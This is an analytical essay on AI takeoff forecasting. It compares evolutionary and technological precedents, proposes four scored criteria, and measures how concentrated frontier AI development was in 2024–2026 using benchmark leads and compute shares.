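# Does frontier AI development from 2024 to 2026 resemble evolution or engineering?

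## Human evolution and ordinary technology as precedents for AI progress

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Nobody has seen one, so forecasters argue from precedent, and two precedents have dominated the argument since 2008. The first is human evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split several million years ago, a short time by evolutionary standards, and humans have since built spacecraft and nuclear weapons. Forecasters who reason from this case expect AI to be modestly useful for a long time and then leap past human ability. The second precedent is ordinary technology, such as ships, computers and chess programs, which improved in small steps and leads other forecasters to expect the same of AI.

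The choice of precedent has practical consequences. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains, gradual progress would give governments and developers time to notice what was coming and to test systems somewhat weaker than the dangerous ones. After a sudden leap, they would have only the safety work they had already finished.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question on a blog in late 2008, and a book collects their exchange. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued the gradualist side in an essay, *Takeoff speeds*.

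### The argument from evolution

Yudkowsky's fullest case, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), begins with brain size. A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but Yudkowsky thinks size explains little of the difference in ability, because the size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection. If a fourfold enlargement of an early hominid brain had been enough to make a human, human evolution would probably have taken much less time. He concludes that most of the gain must have come from better organisation of the brain, which he calls better algorithms. With that better organisation, a modest increase in brain tissue, far short of a hundredfold, was enough to produce a large gain in ability.

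If intelligence had become steadily harder to improve, each step in human evolution should have taken much longer than the last. Yudkowsky sees no sign of this in the fossil record, where the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, though he admits that this is a drastic simplification. Brain growth supports the same conclusion. The human brain burns roughly a fifth of the body's energy, so if hominids had already had all the intelligence they could use, any gain in efficiency would have led to smaller brains. Their brains grew instead, so improvements in organisation evidently made additional brain tissue more useful than before.

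Natural selection improved hominid brains through mutation and recombination, with no foresight. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if an AI could improve itself. Selection put fairly steady pressure on hominid brains from outside, whereas an AI good at AI research would contribute more to its own improvement as it got better.

In a later exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky put more weight on generality. He argued that natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, but the same brains could also handle metallurgy, chemistry and nuclear physics, which their ancestors had never faced. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, but "not 10% of the environmental impact". Likewise, an AI with a nearly human design might achieve very little, while a slightly better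 successor might achieve a great deal.

Yudkowsky sets out at length the obvious objection that people did not get to the Moon by individual brainpower. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and humans can talk, write and build on what earlier generations learned. If the large gain came from crossing a threshold into accumulated knowledge, a lineage may be able to make it only once. Yudkowsky is willing to believe in the threshold but sees no reason to think that humans are 99% of the way past it rather than 10%, since they still cannot copy a skill from one head to another, as AI systems might. That is a fair answer to the claim that no large gains remain, but it helps much less in judging whether the remaining gains would arrive suddenly. The most impressive data all come from one species, and Yudkowsky concedes that growth records can hardly confirm or refute claims about one-time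 gains.

### The argument from technology

Hanson expected AI progress to be closer to the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improved many things over decades. Gears made steam engines possible, steam engines made railways possible, and no single moment counted as industrialisation. Yudkowsky's 2013 report gives the economic reasoning behind a view of this kind, which he attributes to Hanson, though he cautions that Hanson had not confirmed it. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, with vast numbers of people inventing things and reinvesting the proceeds. One AI system would be a small addition to an economy of more than seven billion people, so for some time most progress in AI would come from everybody else's work. Growth could still become very fast on this gradual view. In Hanson's forecast, as Yudkowsky reports it, world output would eventually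 double in somewhere between a month and a year.

Christiano based his version on two premises. The first is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The second is that the slightly worse AI would also transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military power as the better one. If both hold, weaker AI will already have transformed the world when the strongest AI arrives.

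The first premise is close to a truism, and the argument depends on the second. Yudkowsky grants that a precursor nearly always exists if one looks hard enough, but denies that a precursor with most of the ideas has most of the effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but these were not slightly slower versions of it. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added little to the AI techniques of its day but still broke the trend in Go-playing strength. No cryptocurrency in the year before Bitcoin had a tenth as many transactions as Bitcoin did.

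These cases show that jumps happen but not how often, since Yudkowsky picked them because they are jumps. The research group AI Impacts looked for large jumps across many technologies and found them very rare. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the range of human abilities), the group reports that no argument it has seen gives good reason to expect one for AI in particular. This gives gradualists a strong default, but human evolution, the only known instance of human-level intelligence coming into existence, remains an awkward case for them.

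### Christiano's reply on chimpanzees

Christiano did not dispute that humans pulled away fast. He disputed what the fact implies for AI.

He argued that chimpanzees did not evolve under selection for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Those abilities overlap slightly with what helps a chimpanzee survive and breed, enough that evolution eventually produced humans, but for a long time nothing selected for them directly. Simple changes that would make a chimpanzee much better at technology could therefore go unused for millions of years.

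The target of selection can also move. As a creature and its surroundings change, a skill that was once no advantage can become one, and selection then favors the easy improvements one after another. Technological ability appears to leap, though reproductive fitness, which is what selection acts on, may not have changed abruptly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a manufacturer with excellent products that has never set up a sales department. Its sales soar the week it opens one because it had neglected selling until then.

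Christiano argues that humans' eventual success does not show that intelligence always improved fitness, because selection does not favor traits for their benefit to distant descendants and acts mainly on individuals. Much of the benefit of human intelligence goes to groups. For example, an individual who passes knowledge on to the next generation barely gains from doing so.

Unlike evolution, AI developers have been trying to produce useful systems all along. They will therefore make easy improvements in usefulness as they appear, so a large stock of neglected improvements can't build up. Christiano writes that progress in usefulness "is much more likely to be linear".

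He added that the probability of his explanation limits how much anyone can learn from the human case. He made the point in one sentence, but it can be worked out as follows. Suppose that intelligence by its nature improves smoothly, and let *p* be the probability, judged before looking at human history, that selection neglected technological ability in the way he describes. A human-style leap then has a probability of at least *p*. If intelligence instead comes in leaps by nature, the probability of a human-style leap is at most 1. Observing the leap can therefore multiply the odds that intelligence comes in leaps by at most 1/*p*. Someone who gave his explanation a 50% chance and began with a 25% belief in leaps could raise that belief to at most 40%.

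The conclusion therefore depends heavily on *p*. Yudkowsky thinks it is low, replying that theories built to explain away the few inconvenient data points often deserve little prior belief. He accepted that the path to generality should look "at least somewhat different" when people aim at it. But his main reply is that some small changes to a design open up many fields of competence at once, whatever selection was optimizing for when it found one. His evidence is that natural selection made humans by adding relatively few genes to something like a chimpanzee, and many new competences arrived together. This seems right, but it does not fully answer Christiano's point, because it leaves open whether developers who constantly look for such changes will find them early, while AI systems are still weak, or late.

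### Ngo's objection

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), AI researcher Richard Ngo divided Christiano's reply into two claims and gave each a rough probability. He gave 50% to the claim that simple changes would make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, and 30% to the claim that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement to their AI systems.

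Ngo doubts the first claim because culture may not be useful until other abilities are in place. He cites work by Lewis and Laland on how faithfully skills pass from one individual to another. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *q*, a chain of learners lasts on average about 1/(1 − *q*) links, so raising *q* from 90% to 95% lengthens the chain from about ten links to about twenty. A small gain in memory or social skill could then make culture much more valuable. In that case the leap would come from the nature of the problem, and it would have happened even if evolution had steadily selected for culture. Ngo put 40% probability on this explanation, 45% on Christiano's (no direct selection), and 15% on the possibility that culture was too complex for other species to acquire.

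The second claim, that researchers also overlook things, is the one that bears directly on AI companies. The field dismissed neural networks after Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, but they later became its main tool. Ngo adds that such an oversight could matter more in AI than elsewhere, because computing power keeps growing while the idea is overlooked. If more computing power makes a new idea more useful, an idea found ten years late produces a bigger jump than the same idea found on time.

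Developers may also fail to specify what they want, even when they know it. They choose a training signal for a modern AI system, and an optimisation process finds whatever does well on it, so they do not write the system's abilities by hand. In *pretraining*, the first main stage for a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. *Reinforcement learning* makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. Neither training signal is the same as usefulness. Ngo thought developers might well train on the most easily measured tasks that seem to need intelligence and hope that other abilities would follow, as he said had happened with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Usefulness would then be a by-product that could change abruptly, roughly as technology was when evolution selected chimpanzees for fitness.

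Two things weaken the objection. A company that sells its systems learns fairly soon whether customers can use them and can change the training signal in response, which natural selection could not do. Ngo himself also notes that people can fill the gaps in an incomplete AI system, so a system that does half a job well may still be worth having, whereas an animal has to do everything for itself. He ended by calling Christiano's argument plausible but "far from fully convincing", and moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff. But if Christiano's reply depends on developers rewarding roughly the right thing all the time, Ngo has made the disagreement partly about how AI companies work, which evidence from evolution cannot settle.

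### Speed and jumps

"Fast" and "sudden" are often confused in this debate, including in this section so far. The speed of a takeoff is the calendar time it takes. A jump, or discontinuity, is a single step worth many years of progress at the earlier rate, and AI Impacts measures its size in those years. If a score has been rising by ten points a year and one new system raises it by thirty, the jump is worth three years.

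An AI takeoff can be fast without any sudden jump. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point is much higher than the next. Tom Davidson, whose model the essay discusses, estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* classifies such paths as "continuous, but fast".

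Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He predicted a slow takeoff and gave a fast one a probability of about a third. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years means growing 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be faster than anything the world economy has done. Nick Bostrom uses the labels differently. In a scheme that AI Impacts reproduces, he used "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years and "fast" for minutes to days, so much of what Christiano calls slow is moderate for Bostrom.

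The test does not cleanly separate smooth progress from jumps either. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily and have little effect on total output until very late. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of world output and that this part grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total output starts its first one-year doubling after about thirteen months, having grown by only a quarter or so in the four years before. This takeoff counts as fast even though the AI part grew at a constant rate. The test could also miss real jumps in ability if, as Yudkowsky expects, regulation and slow adoption keep them out of the output figures.

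A gradual change can also have an abrupt effect. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Its behavior depended on the multiplication factor, the average number of further neutrons that each neutron produced through fission. The reaction dies away when this factor is below 1 and grows without limit when it is above 1, so a small, gradual increase from 0.999 to 1.001 reverses the outcome. Whether AI progress shows a jump may likewise depend on which quantity one plots.

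World output is too coarse a measure for a few years of AI development. Tests of the models that *frontier developers* build are a more direct measure. These developers are the companies whose best models are at or near the highest measured capability. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The evaluation organisation METR publishes a measure called the *time horizon*, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. At the 50% rate, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled human two hours.

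## Turning the comparison into four scored criteria

AI development resembles evolution in some ways and shipbuilding in others, so an overall verdict on the resemblance is of little use. The arguments from precedent depend on a few features, most of which can be measured. Four matter here: how few companies build the strongest AI, how much they keep secret, what their training methods select for, and how much AI research AI systems do. Each is a *criterion*, a feature of a process that helps predict whether it will advance in jumps or smoothly.

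The rules for scoring the four criteria have to come before the evidence, because almost any fact about an AI company looks a little like something in evolution if one searches for a resemblance afterwards.

### How often ordinary technology jumps

Gradualists rely on the claim that technology rarely advances in sudden jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which ran for about five years, is the main attempt to quantify this.

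The researchers extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years ahead of it each new record came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. They recorded every jump of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large.

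It covered 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, book production and the temperatures at which materials superconduct. Twenty trends had a jump of at least ten years, and fifteen had a large one. Many of these jumps came from sparse or noisy records, where it isn't surprising for a new point to fall far from the fitted line. A researcher therefore counted a jump as *robust* only if they judged that it clearly broke with an established trend. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had a jump that was both large and robust.

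*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) traces all of these to ten events: the pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile, and a superconductor that worked above 90 kelvin. Nuclear weapons show how extreme such a jump can be. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power, and the first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power.

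The 32% figure is too high to use as a base rate for technology in general. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs, and they left about fifty of them unfinished or unexamined. According to AI Impacts (2019), they were deliberately looking for jumps and followed no formal procedure in choosing cases. They treat their figures as a loose upper bound.

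*A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a less selective count, using fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list that was not compiled with jumps in mind. Its author judged that twelve of them, or 24%, had a big jump, and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That makes four in fifty, or 8%. AI Impacts had investigated eight of the same technologies and found jumps in three, so the guess of a third is not unreasonable. But the author worked mostly from Wikipedia entries and admits that someone interested in jumps may see too many. The chance that a technology has a large, robust jump at some point in its history seems closer to 8% than to 32%.

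This is hard to apply to a takeoff because jumps can be counted by year or by progress. Grace reports that the average trend had a 0.1% chance of such a jump per year, or about 0.5% over five years, and that 14% of all progress in the average trend came from these jumps. A takeoff would involve a lot of progress in a few years, so the two figures lead to very different estimates of how likely a jump is. Counting by progress seems more relevant, since a jump can only happen when something is improving, but the 14% is probably too high as well because it comes from the same hand-picked trends.

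The size of a jump also depends on which curve is used to extend the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which steepens towards a vertical line. The same ambiguity will affect any AI measure that was already speeding up.

Two of the 38 trends concern AI. The playing strength of the best chess program never jumped by the equivalent of ten or more years of earlier progress between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition had no such jump either when AlexNet, an influential neural network, beat earlier systems in 2012, though the earlier record covered only two years. Richard Ngo argues in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that technology in general is the wrong comparison, and that a better one is fields where a key resource was becoming exponentially cheaper, such as those that rely on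 DNA sequencing. Computer chess is arguably such a field and progressed without a large jump, but a single game is weak evidence.

### Concentration

Evolution had no developers, so industry concentration has no evolutionary counterpart. This criterion instead tests whether AI still has one of the conditions that keep progress in ordinary technology smooth. When many companies work on the same problem, one of them will usually sell a slightly worse version before anybody sells the better one. With two or three companies, there are fewer of these intermediate products, and a lucky or lavishly funded project can get further ahead.

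Some of the ten historical events fit this account. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel seems to have built the *Great Eastern*, about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, largely because he thought it was a good idea. One businessman, Cyrus Field, seems to have led all five attempts to lay a cable across the Atlantic. The Manhattan Project spent around $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the first nuclear weapons.

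The *Great Eastern*, however, never filled its holds and lost money for years, so its jump in size did not make it much more useful. Competition also does not always prevent jumps. Several teams were preparing to fly the Atlantic non-stop in 1919, and the winners still crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been improving gradually since 1903, but their speed did not matter for Atlantic crossings until their range reached about 1,600 miles.

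Concentration matters more in AI than in shipbuilding because of computing power. Ngo's best guess is that new ideas in AI used to make up for a lack of computing power, and now mainly help researchers use the computing power they have. If so, the developer with the most computing power gains the most from a new idea and can suddenly extend its lead.

The measurement is the number of months other developers take to match the leader's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If these lags have lengthened since the start of 2024, concentration scores +1 for jumps, and if they have shortened, it scores −1. The effect on speed is less clear, because a few rich companies can afford bigger experiments but pursue fewer independent ideas than a crowded field would. The speed score therefore stays at 0 unless there is direct evidence that one effect outweighs the other.

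### Secrecy and internal use

Evolution involves no secrecy, but the barrier between species works somewhat like it. In the discussion below *Surprised by Brains*, a dialogue that Yudkowsky wrote during his 2008 debate with Hanson, one commenter points out that useful genes rarely cross from one species to another, so chimpanzees could not acquire the better brains that early humans had. People, by contrast, imitate and talk to each other, which has limited how far the first group with an innovation could pull ahead. The commenter asks what might stop innovations from continuing to spread this way, and secrecy is an obvious candidate.

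Secrecy can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a developer's best system gains ten points a year on some index, but the company releases nothing for two years. On the day of the release, the public record rises by twenty points. AI Impacts' method does not count this as a jump, because it subtracts the two years that passed. Someone who sees only released products still faces two years of progress in a day. A commenter on *a prior for technological discontinuities* makes a similar complaint about the whole project, asking whether progress in large ships was continuous from the point of view of the Aztecs.

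That is a fair point about surprise, which matters to governments. But surprise is weak evidence about whether AI itself improves in jumps, so a step that appears only in the public record can score at most +1.

*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model inside the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. The main measurement is the time between internal deployment and public release. An increase in that gap since the start of 2024 counts towards jumps, and a decrease counts against them. A second measurement, where available, is how far the best internal system outperforms the best public one on the same tests. For speed, secrecy should slow the field somewhat by keeping useful methods from rivals. It may also speed up the company that keeps the secret, if its unreleased models help with research, but that benefit should be counted only under AI's contribution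 to AI research.

### What training selects for

The direct comparison is fair here because AI development and evolution both search for designs that score well on some target. If Christiano is right, progress will be smooth on that target and may be abrupt in the search's by-products.

The historical trends give this some support. AI Impacts separated measures of a product's *features*, such as the size of a ship, from measures of *performance*, which come close to the purpose of the activity. Eleven of the sixteen feature trends had a jump of a hundred years or more, compared with none of the six performance trends. These counts include jumps the researchers did not consider robust, and six trends is a very small sample. Christiano's argument also depends on trends becoming smoother when people put more effort directly into them, which Grace leaves open. Still, the difference is large and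 in the direction he would predict.

One commenter on Ngo's essay says that the smoothness of progress depends on what a search selects for rather than on how skilled the search is. Even if AI researchers were as blind as natural selection, the commenter would expect smooth progress as long as they kept judging systems by their usefulness. Ngo replies with a thought experiment in which breeders select monkeys over many generations for progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano would expect the monkeys to advance much more smoothly than human ancestors did, while Ngo leans slightly towards expecting a similar leap. AI companies resemble these breeders to the extent that their training rewards what they actually want.

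Christiano concedes that a single training run often shifts abruptly from neglecting a skill to improving it, but he denies that the field as a whole does. A sudden gain in one model on one task is therefore weak evidence against him, so the measurement has to cover many models and many kinds of work.

This criterion concerns *reinforcement learning on reasoning*, in which a model works through problems step by step and earns a reward when a checker accepts the result. Sums and computer programs are easier to check than business plans. If developers mostly reward what is easy to check, and usefulness elsewhere follows in irregular steps, the criterion gets the label "like evolution" and a positive score for jumps. If they reward work that customers pay for, and checked and unchecked work improve together, it gets the label "like ordinary technology" and a score of zero or below. The trends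 in the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon show whether ability jumped when the method arrived. A steeper slope without a jump counts only towards speed.

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human leap had causes peculiar to evolution. The animals of one generation take billions of learning steps between them, but what they learned is lost when they die, and only a slight change in the balance of inherited traits remains. AI developers can save a trained model and continue from it, so they do not have this particular stock of wasted learning to exploit. Even a close match with evolution therefore justifies the label "like evolution" only if AI shares the mechanism that might have caused the leap, in this case a training target that neglects usefulness.

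### AI's contribution to AI research

Neither evolution nor past engineering is a good precedent for AI that improves AI. Hominids did not redesign their own brains, and although engineers have always used tools to make better tools, people did the inventing.

The expected effect is mainly on speed. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a scenario in which early systems such as coding assistants speed up AI research a little, later ones speed it up more, and near-human systems eventually do most of the work. AI Impacts notes that such a feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity, though if it accelerated quickly enough, it would look much like one to people living through it. It also notes that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely become dominant, so the existence of a loop alone earns no points.

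The criterion uses the *acceleration factor*, which is the present rate of capability progress divided by an earlier rate. If a score used to rise by eight points a year and now rises by twelve, the factor is 1.5. Progress can also accelerate because developers have hired more people and bought more chips, so the criterion counts only the part of the acceleration that comes from AI's own work. That part is hard to isolate. Measurements of how much faster researchers work with AI are an imperfect substitute, because a programmer who writes code twice as fast may still spend most of the week waiting for experiments.

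The label is "like ordinary technology" if AI is a useful tool with little effect on the overall rate, and "like neither" if it does a substantial part of the research. A positive score for jumps needs evidence of a threshold, such as a point at which AI research becomes *self-sustaining* and keeps speeding up through AI's own contribution, with no growth in human labour or computing power from outside.

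### The scoring rules

Each criterion gets one label and two scores. The label describes how AI development works now. The scores, one for takeoff speed and one for jumps, run from −2 to +2 and reflect only what has changed since the start of 2024. An industry that was very concentrated in January 2024 and is equally concentrated today therefore scores 0, no matter how much it differs from ordinary technology. For concentration and secrecy, a departure from ordinary technology is labeled "like neither", because evolution has no equivalent of companies.

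| Score | Speed | Jumps |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | The change has made capability progress at least twice as fast. | A condition that kept progress smooth no longer holds, and a broad measure shows a step of a year or more that the change explains. |
| +1 | The change has made progress less than twice as fast, or only indirect evidence points to faster progress. | Such a condition has weakened, but no broad measure shows a step of that size and origin. |
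| 0 | Nothing relevant has clearly changed, or opposite effects roughly cancel. | Nothing relevant has clearly changed, or opposite effects roughly cancel. |
| −1 | The change has slowed progress by less than half, or only indirect evidence points to slower progress. | A condition that keeps progress smooth has strengthened. |
| −2 | The change has cut the rate of progress by half or more. | Such a condition has strengthened, and broad measures stayed on trend through an event that should have produced a step. |

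The threshold of one year of progress is much lower than the ten years AI Impacts required, and a step of that size is not a jump as defined earlier. The lower threshold is needed because the benchmark record for large language models covers only a few years, so requiring ten years of progress in one step would decide the question in the gradualists' favour in advance. Anyone claiming a step must also first state the earlier trend, including its shape and the years it covers, because of what happened to the *Great Eastern*.

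A company's own unconfirmed claim counts for at most one point in either direction, because companies have reasons to exaggerate how useful their models are and only they can see most of what happens inside. Each finding counts under only one criterion, because the criteria overlap and the same fact could otherwise be counted three times. For example, a few large companies can keep secrets more easily than a crowded field can.

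Speed and jumps get separate scores, but they may be related. Fifteen of AI Impacts' 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. For instance, after a superconductor broke the temperature record in 1987, the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41. Grace calls this link between jumps and speed a quick observation that needs checking. If the link holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards. Fast progress would not imply a jump, though, so a high score for speed does not raise the score for jumps.

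The scores are judgements on a rough scale, so +2 does not mean twice as much as +1. The four criteria also deserve different weights, which are set later, when scores are turned into odds. The criteria leave out some differences between brains and computers that could matter a good deal to how a takeoff goes, such as energy use, the supply of training data and the ease of copying a finished system. Most of these differences already existed in 2024, so they would score close to 0 on a sheet that records change.

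## How concentrated frontier AI development is

In late October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had the five highest-scoring models on the Intelligence Index, which the evaluation company Artificial Analysis (2026) compiles from nine benchmarks. Anthropic's best model scored 58, OpenAI's 57 and Google's 50. With two companies at the top, the industry looks very concentrated. For predicting jumps in capability, how closely companies follow one another matters more than how many there are.

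### Choosing a measure

One could count the developers near the top, measure the time that separates them, or compare how much computing power each controls.

The number of companies near the top depends heavily on the cutoff. In ECI scores that Epoch AI published with data to June 2026, only Anthropic was within five points of OpenAI, which makes two companies. A ten-point cutoff adds Google, Meta and three Chinese developers, which makes seven.

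Companies differ in how well they use computing power. By Epoch's central estimates, Google DeepMind had about a third more of it than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but Google's best ECI score in June 2026 was six points lower than Anthropic's.

The score here is based on time because that measure comes closest to testing the gradualists' premise that a slightly worse system arrives first. However, it leaves out unreleased models and wouldn't reveal a leap that all the developers made together.

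The table below gives each developer's position on all of these measures. It converts points into months at 15 points a year, the rate at which the best score in Epoch AI's list of record-setting models rose between August 2025 (150.0) and June 2026 (162.5). The last column, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), is in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak capacity.

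| Developer | Best ECI score by June 2026 | Points behind | Months behind | Computing power used, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.74 million |
| Anthropic | 161.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.19 million |
| Google | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5 | 1.58 million |
| Meta | 154.6 | 6.7 | 5 | 1.00 million |
| Alibaba | 153.2 | 8.1 | 6 | no estimate |
| Z.ai | 152.7 | 8.6 | 7 | no estimate |
| Moonshot | 151.4 | 9.9 | 8 | no estimate |
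| DeepSeek | 149.7 | 11.6 | 9 | no estimate |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 148.9 | 12.4 | 10 | 0.62 million |

Small differences in score mean little. The uncertainty interval for OpenAI's best model runs from 158 to 170, which covers Anthropic's score easily.

### How long leads last

OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top ECI score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from Claude 3 Opus to June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

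The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, which overstates how often it passed between companies, because OpenAI often overtook itself. OpenAI built seven of the nine models that set a record between 10 June 2025 and 9 June 2026 in Epoch AI's list. Google led for 23 days in November and December 2025, and OpenAI led for the other 341 days, until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 narrowly passed it. The seven-week median does not show that one company led for nearly the whole year.

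Who leads also depends on the edition of the index, because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds models and benchmarks. Fable 5 is 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in the list of records, but 0.3 points behind it in the edition used for the table above. A third edition, which Epoch used to compare open and closed models, would give Google an extra two weeks in the lead in early 2026.

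The time a rival company takes to match a leading score is less sensitive to such details. In the same edition as the table, the waits were:

- Google took 103 days to match OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. Anthropic missed it by 0.4 points after 109 days and passed it after 182.
- OpenAI took 23 days to match Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, and Anthropic took 79.
- Anthropic took 56 days to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, and Google took 70.
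- Anthropic took 84 days to match OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026. Google had not matched it by June.

The closest rival therefore needed between three weeks and three and a half months to catch up, compared with almost a year for GPT-4. Some of that shortening may be due to faster progress across the field rather than closer competition. But even a doubling of the pace would have cut GPT-4's lead only to about 176 days, still much longer than any of these waits. Most of the change came in the first half of 2024, and there is no clear trend after that.

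Results from other tests in the autumn of 2026 fit the same pattern. In late October, Google was eight points behind on the Intelligence Index. According to a later roundup, PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had since taken the lead, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had just retaken it with a score of 65. On 26 November, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology, though they judged it bad at software engineering. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each led a test at some point that autumn, which is hard to reconcile with one company pulling away.

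### Open-weight and Chinese developers

*Open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, spread capability well beyond the few companies that can afford frontier training.

Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This method favors open-weight models because it counts a statistical near-tie as catching up. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, which is a little over six months at 15 points a year. The stricter figure therefore seems closer to what most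 people would mean by being behind.

Even six months may understate how far open-weight models trail the best models. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, plausibly because their developers tune them more to public ones. The October revision of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index seems to support this. Once 60% of the index relied on private test sets or held-out answers, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight one widened from 3 points to 12. The revision also replaced several benchmarks, so private questions may explain only part of the change. In addition, the top open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was not yet available to download. The best model that people could download scored 32, which was 26 points behind the best model overall and below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5.

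Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from 4 to 14. The June 2026 scores roughly agree with that average, since Z.ai's GLM-5.1 matched GPT-5 after eight months. China's six leading AI firms also earn only about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

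These developers do little to keep the best companies close together, but they do supply the weaker versions that gradualists expect, in large numbers. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page ranks that model 61st of 240, although it was second of 148 when Anthropic released it in November 2025. Some of the sixty models above it must be variants from the same few companies, but a buyer who cannot get the best model can still get one that would have led the field several months earlier.

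### Who controls the computing power

Ownership of computing power is more concentrated than capability is. Epoch AI reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Google alone owns about a quarter and Meta about a tenth. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, and Epoch AI says their share has fallen over time.

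But for this criterion, use is a better measure than ownership, because the share of hardware a company owns differs from the share it has available for building frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly everything they use. Google says that about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips for advertising and content recommendations.

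By the central estimates, the five American developers in the table together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were operating worldwide, assuming that a chip takes three months to go from sale to use. On these figures, OpenAI had about 11% of that total, Google DeepMind 10%, Anthropic 7%, Meta's frontier lab 6% and xAI 4%, for a combined 38%.

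The individual estimates are rough. OpenAI's 90% interval runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million and DeepMind's from 1.01 to 2.55 million, so it isn't clear which had more. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the totals also include chips used to answer customers' questions. OpenAI used only about half of its computing power for research and training in 2025.

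The leaders' share is growing. OpenAI's computing power increased about seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025. It roughly quadrupled in 2025 alone, while the world total tripled. In what Epoch AI calls a naive illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world total, and their computing power keeps growing a third faster than that total. Their share would then double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

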